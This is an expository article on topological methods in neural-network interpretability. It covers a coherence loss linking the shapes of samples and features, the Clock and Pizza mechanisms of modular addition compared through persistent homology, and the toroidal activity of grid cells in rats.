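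The idea comes partly from brain cells that fire only when an animal faces a certain way, and partly from a theorem Dowker proved in 1952 about tables of zeros and ones. Such a table gives two complexes. In the first, a group of samples forms a simplex whenever some feature has a 1 for all of them. In the second, a group of features forms a simplex whenever some sample has a 1 for all of them. Dowker proved that the two complexes have the same holes for any table. No such theorem holds for Vietoris-Rips complexes, which depend on distances, so Gaukstad and colleagues looked for a condition on the table that would make the shapes of the samples and features agree.

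### Locality and covering

The method needs activations that are never negative, so that they can serve as weights. Let $M_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on sample $i$, let $r_i$ be the row of sample $i$ and let $c_j$ be the column of feature $j$. In the experiments, the weights are squared activations, divided by their sum over a row or a column:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{ik}^2},\qquad v_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2}$$

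The barycentric maps use these weights to cross from one cloud to the other. The map $\phi$ sends a sample to the weighted average of the features it activates, and $\psi$ sends a feature to the weighted average of the samples that activate it:

$$\phi(r_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad \psi(c_j)=\sum_i v_{ij}\,r_i$$

Here is a small example with four samples and four features.

| Sample | A | B | C | D |
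|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The samples are the corners of a square with side length 2, and so are the features. Sample 1 gives feature A a weight of 2/3 and features B and D a weight of 1/6 each. Its image under $\phi$ is (5/3, 1, 1/3, 1), which is closest to feature A.

Locality requires the features that a sample activates to lie close together. Covering requires the sample to lie close to where $\psi$ sends those features. For each sample, the two quantities are

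$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lVert \phi(r_i)-c_j\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lVert r_i-\psi(c_j)\rVert^2$$

and each feature has the corresponding pair, with the roles of samples and features exchanged. Since the two clouds may have very different scales, all distances are in units of the mean pairwise distance of the cloud they belong to. The table is ε-coherent if none of these quantities exceeds ε for any sample or feature. In the example they all equal 0.21.

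ε can be zero only if the samples fall into separate groups, each with its own features and constant activations. A continuous shape such as a ring needs overlapping features, so its ε is always above zero. The training loss, called Coh, therefore counts only the excess above a target of 0.1. It averages this excess across the 15 worst samples and the 15 worst features in each batch, and training minimises Coh together with the network's ordinary loss.

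### From coherence to an interleaving

By the theorem, if a table is ε-coherent and both barycentric maps are 1-Lipschitz (they never increase the distance between two points), then the Vietoris-Rips filtrations of the samples and the features are $\sqrt\varepsilon$-interleaved.

The barycentric maps usually land between points, so the proof first moves each image to the nearest point. $\Phi(r)$ is the feature nearest to $\phi(r)$, and $\Psi(c)$ is the sample nearest to $\psi(c)$. By locality, the weighted average squared distance from $\phi(r)$ to the features that $r$ activates is at most $\varepsilon$. The squared distance to the nearest feature is no larger than that average, so $\Phi(r)$ is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $\phi(r)$.

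If two samples are at distance $d$, their images under $\phi$ are at most $d$ apart. Moving each image to its nearest feature adds at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to that distance, so the two features are at most $d+2\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart. A simplex of samples at one distance threshold therefore maps to a simplex of features at a threshold $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ higher.

The round trip has to end near its start. The feature $\Phi(r)$ is, on a weighted average, within $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the features that $r$ activates, and $\psi$ doesn't increase that distance. By covering, $\psi$ sends those features to within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $r$, again on average. So $\psi(\Phi(r))$ is within $3\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $r$, and moving to the nearest sample brings the total to $4\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is what two shifts of $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ allow. Gaukstad and colleagues get a slightly smaller total by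 extending $\phi$ and $\psi$ linearly to all weighted averages of points. That extension may not exist when there are more samples than features, but the argument above doesn't depend on it.

The 1-Lipschitz condition matters more than the paper suggests. According to the paper, maps that stretch distances by at most a factor $K$ give a $K\sqrt\varepsilon$-interleaving. This fails when two identical samples activate only feature A and two other identical samples activate only feature B, all with strength 1. Here ε is zero, so the barcodes should be identical, but in units of the mean pairwise distance, the two groups of samples are 1.5 apart and the two features are 1 apart. The bound fails because stretching changes a distance in proportion to its length, and a fixed shift can't account for that at every scale.

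### Why features on a ring cover arcs

Suppose the samples lie evenly on a circle of radius $R$, as images of one object at every rotation might. The mean distance between two samples is $4R/\pi$, or about $1.27R$. If a feature responds equally at two opposite angles, the weighted average of its samples is the centre of the circle, a distance $R$ from both. Its variance is $R^2$, or 0.62 in normalized units, which is far too high if ε is 0.14. A feature that responds evenly along a single arc passes if the arc is no wider than about 100 degrees. Covering then spreads the arcs around the whole circle, because every sample must lie near the weighted average of some feature's samples.

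According to the paper's abstract, coherent features must tile the circle into contiguous arcs, but the definition limits only how spread out a feature's responses are. A feature with two narrow peaks 57 degrees apart and no response between them would also pass at 0.14.

Sparsity, the more usual way to make features interpretable, limits how many samples a feature responds to. Gaukstad and colleagues contrast this with coherence, which controls what the feature responds to. With 72 rotation angles, a feature that fires only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees is active on less than 6% of the samples, but its variance is the full 0.62. A feature that covers 100 degrees is active on 28% and passes the coherence test.

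Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. *geometry of features in mechanistic interpretability 1*, a post on imposing geometric structure on such features, cites the complaint that this kind of method leaves the geometry of the features unexplained. Still, sparse features sometimes have a clear geometry even when trained without a coherence loss. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a finding by Engels and colleagues that some sparse autoencoder features in language models form circles that correspond to the days of the week or the months of the year.

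### Circles and rotated digits

The first experiments used autoencoders with 256 latent features, trained without labels. Classifiers are less suitable because they tend to shrink each class almost to a point, which leaves no shape within the class for the features to mirror.

One dataset had 20,000 points on two separate circles in a 512-dimensional space. Another had images of the handwritten digit 6, rotated to 72 angles with 250 images at each. The researchers compared Coh with a plain autoencoder and with a standard sparsity penalty. They called a feature tuned if its mean resultant length was above 0.5. To calculate this length, they averaged unit vectors pointing at the samples' angles, weighted by the feature's activation, and measured the length of the average. It is 1 if the feature responds at only one angle and 0 if it responds equally at all angles.

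| Data | Training | Features active per sample | Tuned features | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | plain | 83% | 43% | 0.53 |
| Two circles | sparsity | 29% | 52% | 4.62 |
| Two circles | Coh | 74% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Rotated 6 | plain | 53% | 44% | 1.11 |
| Rotated 6 | sparsity | 20% | 63% | 3.67 |
| Rotated 6 | Coh | 33% | 100% | 0.15 |

The two-circle figures come from a single run, and the digit figures are averages over five seeds. Reconstruction errors were almost the same for all three methods. On the two circles, 90% of the Coh features had more than three quarters of their activation on one circle, compared with 1% under sparsity. Tests on a sphere and a torus gave similar results.

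The 100% depends on the loss more than it appears to. On a perfect circle, if we weight the arrows by squared activations, a feature's variance is $0.62\,(1-L^2)$, where $L$ is the mean resultant length. Any feature with a variance below 0.46 then counts as tuned, so a network that reaches 0.15 meets the criterion almost automatically. The threshold is also lenient, since a feature that responded evenly over 217 degrees would meet it.

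The more informative result is that the loss reached such low values without using the angles and with little effect on reconstruction. The choice of sparsity penalty doesn't explain the gap either, since the share of tuned features for the digit 6 never rose above 68% across six penalty strengths. Gaukstad and colleagues also extracted an angle for each feature from the ring the features formed, and gave each image the angle of its most active feature. These angles agreed closely with the true rotations, so the ring could be used to estimate an image's rotation.

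### How much the theorem guarantees

With ε at 0.14, the two-circle network has a shift δ of $\sqrt{0.14}$, or about 0.37. *Induced Matchings and the Algebraic Stability of Persistence Barcodes* (2013) shows, by constructing an explicit matching, that a δ-interleaving must match every bar longer than 2δ, but shorter bars may vanish. Whether a clean ring's bar is longer than 2δ depends on how scale is defined. The paper's appendix joins two points at scale $t$ when they are within $2t$ of each other, so its scale is a radius.

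*The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) proves that a circle's loop survives until the threshold reaches a third of the circumference. On a circle of radius $R$, points that far apart along the circle are $\sqrt3R$ apart in a straight line, or 1.36 times the mean pairwise distance.

| In units of the mean pairwise distance | As a radius | As a distance |
|---|---|---|
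| Shift δ at ε = 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Bars up to this length may vanish (2δ) | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Loop of a perfect circle | 0.68 | 1.36 |

The loop is too short for the guarantee to apply, so under the theorem the samples could form a perfect ring while the features form none. Comparing the loop's 1.36 with the 0.75 in the first column would wrongly suggest that the loop was safe. The guarantee holds only when ε is below about 0.116, so a network that fully met the training target of 0.1 would just qualify.

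That calculation is for a single perfect circle, and the loop lasts for fewer mean distances in other shapes. *The connectivity of Vietoris-Rips complexes of spheres* (2024) gives the corresponding scale for ellipses, which is the side length of the smallest equilateral triangle inscribed in the ellipse. For an ellipse 1.4 times as long as it is wide, the loop lasts about 1.3 mean distances. With two circles, the distances between them raise the mean, which shortens each loop's lifetime relative to the mean. Moving the circles farther apart makes it easier to guarantee that the features form two pieces but harder to guarantee the loops.

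Two further details weaken the guarantee in practice. The theorem requires the largest variance and covering over all samples and features, but the loss averages the worst 15, so a few points can remain above the average. The theorem also requires $\phi$ to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases distances. This held for all sampled pairs from the two circles, but $\phi$ violated it slightly for the digit 6, increasing the distance in about 4% of sampled pairs, by 4.5% on average.

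The bound is also very conservative. In the four-by-four example, it allows any bar shorter than 1.85 times the mean distance to vanish. The square's diagonal is 1.24 times the mean distance, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its loop, even though the samples and features form identical squares. The trained networks behaved similarly. With Coh, the persistence diagrams of both samples and features showed the expected loops, two for the two circles and one for the digit 6. The evidence that the shapes match comes from these diagrams, while the theorem mainly helps explain why the loss should bring them closer. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams would be a tighter measure of the match than ε.

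### Words in a small language model

Gaukstad and colleagues then applied the loss to the word vectors of a small version of BERT, with words as the samples. The model had two transformer blocks, 256 features per word and a vocabulary of the 2,000 most frequent words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared Coh with a model whose word vectors were non-negative but otherwise unconstrained.

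To score a feature, they gave its ten most strongly activating words to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asked whether all ten shared a category. For a second score, they searched an ordinary, separately trained embedding for the word whose 20 nearest neighbours best matched the feature's top 20 words.

| Average over five seeds | Coh | Non-negative only |
|---|---|---|
| Features judged interpretable by Claude | 87.6 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
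| Features with more than half their top words in one neighbourhood | 77.4 of 256 | 1.0 of 256 |
| Accuracy in predicting hidden words | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Some features are easy to recognise, such as those that respond most to male first names, units of measurement or family members. In the first seed, Claude accepted 81 features, of which 19 concern numbers or years and 32 are groups of verbs, often with labels as broad as "past action verbs". Its judgments were also inconsistent. Claude accepted a feature labelled "institutional buildings" whose top words include "battery", and one labelled "two-digit numbers" that includes 8. In the other model, it rejected a list of place names that also contained "moving" and "located". The researchers advise treating the exact counts with caution.

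The second score doesn't depend on Claude and shows much the same gap, so the difference between the two models is probably real. But this score measures whether a feature's top words are close in meaning, which is nearly what the loss optimizes. The experiment also had no sparse model, so it doesn't show that coherence works better than sparsity on language. And a list of top words doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a category when it predicts a hidden word. Changing the activation of the family feature and observing the predictions would test that.

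Training on words also showed that the network could lower the loss by splitting the vocabulary into two groups, such as verbs and everything else, and pushing them far apart. This raises the mean pairwise distance, which makes every variance look smaller without organising the words within each group. Gaukstad and colleagues countered this by also computing the loss on neighbourhoods of 128 words and the 32 features most active on them.

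Because of the loophole, a single value of ε gives little information about fine structure. The average coherence score for the BERT models was 0.21. If that were the true ε, bars up to about 1.8 mean distances long could vanish. Two tight groups of equal size are 2 mean distances apart, so the theorem would guarantee that such a split survives, but not the finer arrangement of words that makes the features readable.

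### One task, two shapes

In the last autoencoder experiment, the images showed two digits, 3 and 7, each at 72 angles. The natural shape for such data is two separate rings. Across ten runs that differed only in random seed, some networks trained with Coh learned two rings, while others put both digits on a single ring. The persistence diagrams confirm this, with a long H0 bar marking the gap between the digits in the first case but not in the second.

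The table below gives averages and standard deviations over the ten seeds. A feature counts as pure if more than three quarters of its activation comes from one digit. In the second column, angles half a turn apart count as equal.

| Training | Tuned | Tuned, ignoring half-turns | Pure | Locality | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 ± 2% | 17 ± 4% | 6 ± 2% | 0.64 | 0.009 |
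| Sparsity | 35 ± 5% | 29 ± 4% | 9 ± 1% | 1.08 | 0.008 |
| Coh | 26 ± 27% | 88 ± 11% | 45 ± 36% | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| Coh and stronger sparsity | 99 ± 1% | 99 ± 1% | 92 ± 2% | 0.15 | 0.014 |

Coherence hardly varied between seeds (standard deviation 0.01), but purity varied widely. Both arrangements therefore satisfy the loss equally well. Adding a sparsity penalty 20 times as strong as the one used alone reliably produced two rings but raised the reconstruction error by more than half.

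Models trained on the same task can therefore differ in shape even when only the seed changes. Wayland and colleagues compared only landscape norms across eight seeds, whereas here the numbers of pieces and loops differ. This experiment doesn't show how common such differences are in ordinary training, because the coherence loss may itself make the digits more likely to merge. In a series of runs with increasing weight on the loss, the digits merged in both of the runs with the highest weights.

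The merged networks' latent vectors must still distinguish the digits, although Gaukstad and colleagues describe these networks as losing the information about which digit an image shows. The decoder receives only the latent vector, so if a 3 and a 7 had the same vector, it would output a compromise between them and the error would rise. Yet the error was the same across seeds to three decimal places. The digits may form two adjacent rings, too close together for their separation to stand out in a persistence diagram.

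If so, the two kinds of network contain the same information at different scales, and a translation between them may exist even though they have different numbers of prominent loops. Training a simple classifier to tell 3s from 7s on the merged ring would show whether the digits are still separable. Stitching the encoder of one kind to the decoder of the other would test the translation directly.

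## Networks that add on a clock face: comparing mechanisms that are already understood

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody knew how either network did its task, so nobody could check whether a similar shape meant a similar computation. Modular addition is an exception. By studying weights and activations, researchers have worked out how small networks perform it, and by 2023 they had reported two different mechanisms. A paper from late 2025 compared the shapes of the representations and concluded that the networks all use the same algorithm.

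### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 2. The network takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $n-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. Most of the experiments below use $n=59$, so there are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. The network receives each number only as an arbitrary symbol and learns a vector for it, called its embedding.

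*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with discovering in 2022 that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when their embeddings form a circle. A circle of frequency $f$ places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi f/n$:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

With $n=12$ and $f=1$, this is an ordinary clock face. With $f=5$, each step is 150° instead of 30°, so 8 is at 120° and 6 is at 180°. Their angles add up to 300°, which is the angle of 2, so the method works at this frequency too. Networks usually learn several circles at once. Two answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

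### The Clock and the Pizza

The network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a transformer that added modulo 113 with five circles. They found that it combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ with the identity

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

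and a similar one for the sine, then compares the result with the angle of each $c$. This is the Clock mechanism. It requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention step can provide. Attention computes from the inputs how much weight each one gets, then multiplies the inputs' vectors by those weights.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second mechanism in transformers whose attention always gives both inputs the same weight. These networks simply add the two embeddings:

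$$E_a+E_b=2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr)$$

Pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both give 2. The average of the first pair is at 1 o'clock, and that of the second lies towards 7 o'clock, on the opposite side. The network has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A layer of ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, can compute absolute values. The lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the mechanism the Pizza.

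For one circle, the two mechanisms give these logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ (8 and 10). A Pizza network therefore needs other circles to add such pairs correctly.

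Zhong and colleagues built two metrics from these differences. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is 1 for the Pizza formula, in which only the sum of the embeddings matters, and averages 0 over all inputs for the Clock formula. Distance irrelevance compares the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$ to its spread among all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the Pizza formula. They also removed all but three circles from the embeddings of two typical networks and measured the networks' remaining accuracy.

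| | Model A (fixed attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of $a-b$, while Model B's didn't depend on $a-b$. Model A fits the Pizza formula closely. Model B is nearer to the Clock, but its gradient symmetricity of 0.33 suggests a mixture of the two, the kind of hybrid Zhong and colleagues expected.

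They then trained many transformers with attention set between fixed and fully learned. The Pizza dominated when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with the switch occurring at stronger attention in wider networks. But architecture alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. After several tries, they trained a wide transformer with fully learned attention that was a Pizza by both metrics. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which neither formula covers.

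### One point cloud for each frequency

The two mechanisms appeared to contradict universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar internal mechanisms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the contradiction disappears when we study whole groups of neurons instead of individual neurons and weights.

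They recorded each neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, for all 3,481 input pairs. These values form a 59-by-59 table, and a Fourier transform of the table gives the neuron's main frequency. Neurons with the same main frequency form a group. A group of $m$ neurons gives a cloud of points in $m$ dimensions, with one point for each input pair.

To predict the shape of these clouds, they used a model of the neurons from earlier work:

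$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. If they are equal, with common value $\phi$, the formula expands to

$$N(a,b)=(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

If each neuron's two phases are equal, every neuron in the group is a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the coordinates of $E_a+E_b$, and the cloud is a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one loop for $a$ and one for $b$. If a Clock had already multiplied the embeddings in its attention step, all pairs with the same sum would fall on the same point, so the cloud would be a circle.

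Homology can tell these shapes apart, since a disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the program Ripser to compute persistent homology for networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random seeds for each model. They compared the two kinds of transformer with two simpler networks that have no attention. MLP-Add adds the embeddings, and MLP-Concat places them side by side.

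| Architecture | Variance in the first layer (one example each) | Usual shape in the first layer | Shape in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | over 99% in two directions | disc | disc or circle |
| Fixed attention | over 99% in two directions | disc | disc or circle |
| Learned attention | over 99% in two directions | disc | disc or circle, with fewer discs |
| MLP-Concat | about 25% in each of four directions | torus | circle |

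For the variance measurements on transformers, they used one Pizza and one Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Clock network also formed a disc. This is their strongest result, because Zhong and colleagues had assigned that network to the other mechanism.

They also compared the phases on a larger scale, in one-layer networks. For each neuron, they found the pair $(a,b)$ that activates it most, which lies on the line $a=b$ if the neuron's phases are equal. The main text gives a total of 703 networks, but the appendix gives 703 for each architecture. The following table shows the distances between architectures on this measure and on the two metrics of Zhong and colleagues. Each distance is a maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed about 1.41 in the version used here.

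| Architectures compared | Neuron peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and fixed attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| MLP-Concat and fixed attention | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The two kinds of transformer have very similar neuron peaks, but their gradient symmetricity differs considerably. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this difference small in their text but label it "very strong" in their table. They also draw conflicting conclusions about MLP-Add, describing it as nearly the same as both transformers in the main text but calling the transformers "far from vector addition" in the appendix.

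These averages also compare architectures, whereas Zhong and colleagues classified individual networks. Their metrics classify some networks with learned attention as Pizzas, so a collection of such networks may contain both mechanisms. It would be more informative to select the networks with high distance irrelevance and compute their homology separately.

### Is the distinction an artefact?

There is a good argument that the two metrics don't identify two separate mechanisms. We can rewrite the model neuron as a product:

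$$N(a,b)=2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)+\phi_L-\phi_R}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)+\phi_L+\phi_R}{2}$$

If $\phi_L=\phi_R$ in every neuron, all the neurons respond weakly to the same values of $a-b$, and the logits have the Pizza's extra factor. If the phase differences are spread evenly, different neurons are weak at different values of $a-b$. The average size of the first factor is then the same for every pair, so a ReLU layer with suitable output weights can produce the Clock's logits without multiplication in attention. This would explain why MLP-Concat, which has no attention, has the high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity of a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the metrics only detect whether the phases differ.

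Earlier work by members of the group supports the same conclusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that Pizza neurons look just like the model neurons once the inputs are reordered to match each neuron's frequency. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that in both Clock and Pizza networks, the number of frequencies needed grows logarithmically, with almost the same constants.

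But equal shape is weaker evidence than it seems, because the design of the network often fixes the shape in advance. In MLP-Add, MLP-Concat and the transformer with fixed attention, the first layer receives a fixed linear combination of the two embeddings. If the embeddings are circles, the cloud must be a torus or a flattened torus, whatever the later layers do. The result was in doubt only for learned attention, where the theorem assumes that neurons follow the formula above. That assumption already excludes the Clock, so the evidence has to come from the trained networks.

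Those networks' representations don't lie exactly on the disc, and the small deviations may matter. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs land very close to the disc's centre, within 3% of its radius, where it is hard to read off their sum. Yet Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on $a-b$. The published Clock network, presumably Model B, has up to 1% of its variance outside the two main directions. That allows typical displacements of up to 7% of the disc's radius, more than those pairs' distance from the centre, so information that barely affects the shape could determine the answer.

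Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge one possible source. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons also contain a term that depends directly on $a+b$, as multiplication in attention would produce. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity. The disagreement is then partly about how much the output depends on this term, which we can't determine by counting holes.

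The logits are a better place to look for a difference. For a single frequency, the Clock formula puts the logits on a circle, while the Pizza formula fills a disc except for a hole whose radius is less than 3% of the disc's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found discs among the logits, checked some of them by hand, and concluded that persistent homology had missed a small hole. But the two formulas differ in the size of the hole, which counting loops ignores. The length of the loop's bar, relative to the size of the cloud, would measure it.

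Nanda and colleagues' results are also consistent with both views. They read the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$ from the activations after the ReLU, and a pure Clock term explained 93 to 98% of the variance. In a pure Pizza, it would explain only $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, so their network wasn't a pure Pizza. But a spread of phases could produce the same result without multiplication in attention. They also found that 433 of 512 neurons fit formulas containing products of sines and cosines, while the later work found simple sums. These findings needn't conflict, because the later analysis used values before the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of cosines creates such products.

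Even two networks with exactly the same disc could use different algorithms to compute the answer. Zhong and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the point on the disc directly with a line for each candidate $c$. It gives the correct answer but produces a different pattern of logits, and they note that it is uncommon in trained networks. The group's workshop abstract, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, concludes only that the representations are equivalent, while the full paper claims that the networks use the same algorithm.

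Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it, which would account for both the disc and the torus. This is a looser universality than topological equivalence, since a disc and a torus have different numbers of loops and voids. Projection can also destroy information. Flattening the torus onto the disc sends all pairs of exactly opposite inputs to the centre, which creates the weakness that distinguishes the Pizza.

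### Interventions that could decide

Removing frequencies from a network shows which circles it uses. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five main frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that altering a recurrent network's weights showed that its accuracy depended on a few frequencies. But the Clock and the Pizza use the same frequencies, so these interventions can't distinguish them.

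A more direct test would replace the learned attention in a trained Clock network with its average over all inputs, keeping only one circle. If the network then failed on nearly opposite pairs, it would have been relying on attention to separate them. If nothing changed, attention wouldn't be doing the multiplication. Another test would remove the part of the pre-activations that lies off the disc and run the rest of the network as usual, with a random part of the same size removed as a control.

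Weight analysis could then locate the step that combines the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues did this for a Pizza network without attention. Nearly every hidden neuron contributed to only one circle, and the first circle used 44 of them. They combined these neurons using the network's output weights and plotted the result against the direction $t$ of the point on the disc. The curve was close to $8\cos(2t+2)$, so the ReLU layer had doubled the angle, as the Pizza algorithm requires. The same analysis of a network with learned attention would show whether its ReLU layer also doubles the angle or receives the angle of the sum from attention.

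Work from 2026 has not settled why some networks form a disc and others a torus. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) bears on the question by studying how phases align during training. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*, again found a torus in four dimensions when networks learned a related task, in which the inputs are lists of numbers added entry by entry modulo a prime.

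The difference between a representation's shape and the model's mechanism is clearer in a large language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12 on the circle in which it represents the months. It uses the same addition mechanism for other cyclic concepts, whatever their period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which covers the same work, describes this mechanism as operating on circular representations of numbers. The calculation therefore involves circles, but the circle of months doesn't reveal how the model adds.

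## Comparing brains with networks: topological similarity analysis and the grid-cell torus

The torus that some networks form when they add two numbers also occurs in the activity of grid cells in rats' brains. These cells help the brain map the animal's position. As a rat crosses a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern. Theorists predicted the torus years before anyone could record enough cells at once to look for it. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found it using persistent homology (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022).

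### Why grid cells should form a torus

Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' patterns have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift, as *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) explains. The module's combined activity therefore repeats across the floor, which can be divided into identical rhombuses that match the pattern. Two spots at the same position in different rhombuses produce the same activity, so leaving a rhombus on the right is equivalent to entering it on the left, and the same holds for the other two sides. Gluing the opposite sides of a rhombus together gives a torus.

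This pattern has two main explanations. In continuous attractor networks, connections among the grid cells allow only combinations of activity that together form a torus. Feedforward models derive the pattern from signals the grid cells receive from elsewhere. Both kinds of model can produce a torus while a rat explores a room. The attractor models also predict that the torus will stay the same when the outside signals change, including during sleep.

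### From spikes to a barcode

Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules. After they excluded grid cells that also respond to head direction, each module had between 65 and 165 cells. Each point in their point clouds represents a moment in time, rather than an input as in the earlier comparisons, and its coordinates are the cells' firing rates at that moment.

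They turned the spikes into a barcode in five steps:

1. Smooth each cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds and sample the firing rates every 50 milliseconds. For awake rats, drop the moments when the animal was nearly still.
2. Keep the 15,000 moments with the most activity.
3. Put all cells on a common scale and project the cloud onto its first six principal components.
4. Keep 1,200 points that best represent the dense parts of the cloud, and compute a new distance table in which two points are close if they are strong neighbours.
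5. Compute the persistent homology of the Vietoris-Rips filtration of that table.

The projection was necessary to show the torus clearly, and the choice of six components has a theoretical basis. An ideal grid pattern is the sum of three plane waves, and describing the position along each wave takes a sine and a cosine, so the torus fits in six dimensions.

In the open room, all six modules had the barcode of a torus, with four long bars representing one component, two loops and one void. To test whether the bars could be accidental, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity by a different random amount of time and reran the whole analysis, repeating this procedure 1,000 times. Each of the four bars was longer than every bar of the same dimension in the shuffled data.

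The shuffling leaves each cell's own firing almost unchanged but destroys the coordination between cells. It therefore shows that the bars come from this coordination and not from the processing steps alone, but it doesn't rule out coordinated activity with a different shape. Gardner and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not yet well established.

Like a torus, a sphere with two rings attached at a point has one piece, two loops and one void. So does the Klein bottle, a closed surface without an inside or an outside, if we compute homology modulo 2. Gardner and colleagues worked modulo 47, where the Klein bottle has only one loop and no void, so their barcodes exclude it. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) lists the conditions under which homology identifies a surface. The shape must be two-dimensional around every point,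 have no edges or singular points, and be orientable. The Klein bottle is not orientable, and the sphere with rings is one-dimensional along the rings. A barcode can't verify all these conditions, so Gardner and colleagues examined the shape in another way.

### Reading a position off the torus

A long H1 bar is evidence of a loop, and we can also use it to assign an angle to every point of the cloud. The computation gives each edge of the complex a whole number, so that the numbers add up to one along a path that goes once around the hole and to zero along a path that encloses no hole. A least-squares fit then spreads this single turn as evenly as possible over the edges. Adding up the adjusted values along a path from a starting point to any other point gives that point's angle.

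The two long H1 bars give two angles for each moment, which together specify a position on the torus. Gardner and colleagues found that the two directions meet at 60 degrees, as a hexagonal pattern requires. Nearly every cell fired around a single position on the torus, even though it fired in many places in the room. The position on the torus moved smoothly as the rat ran.

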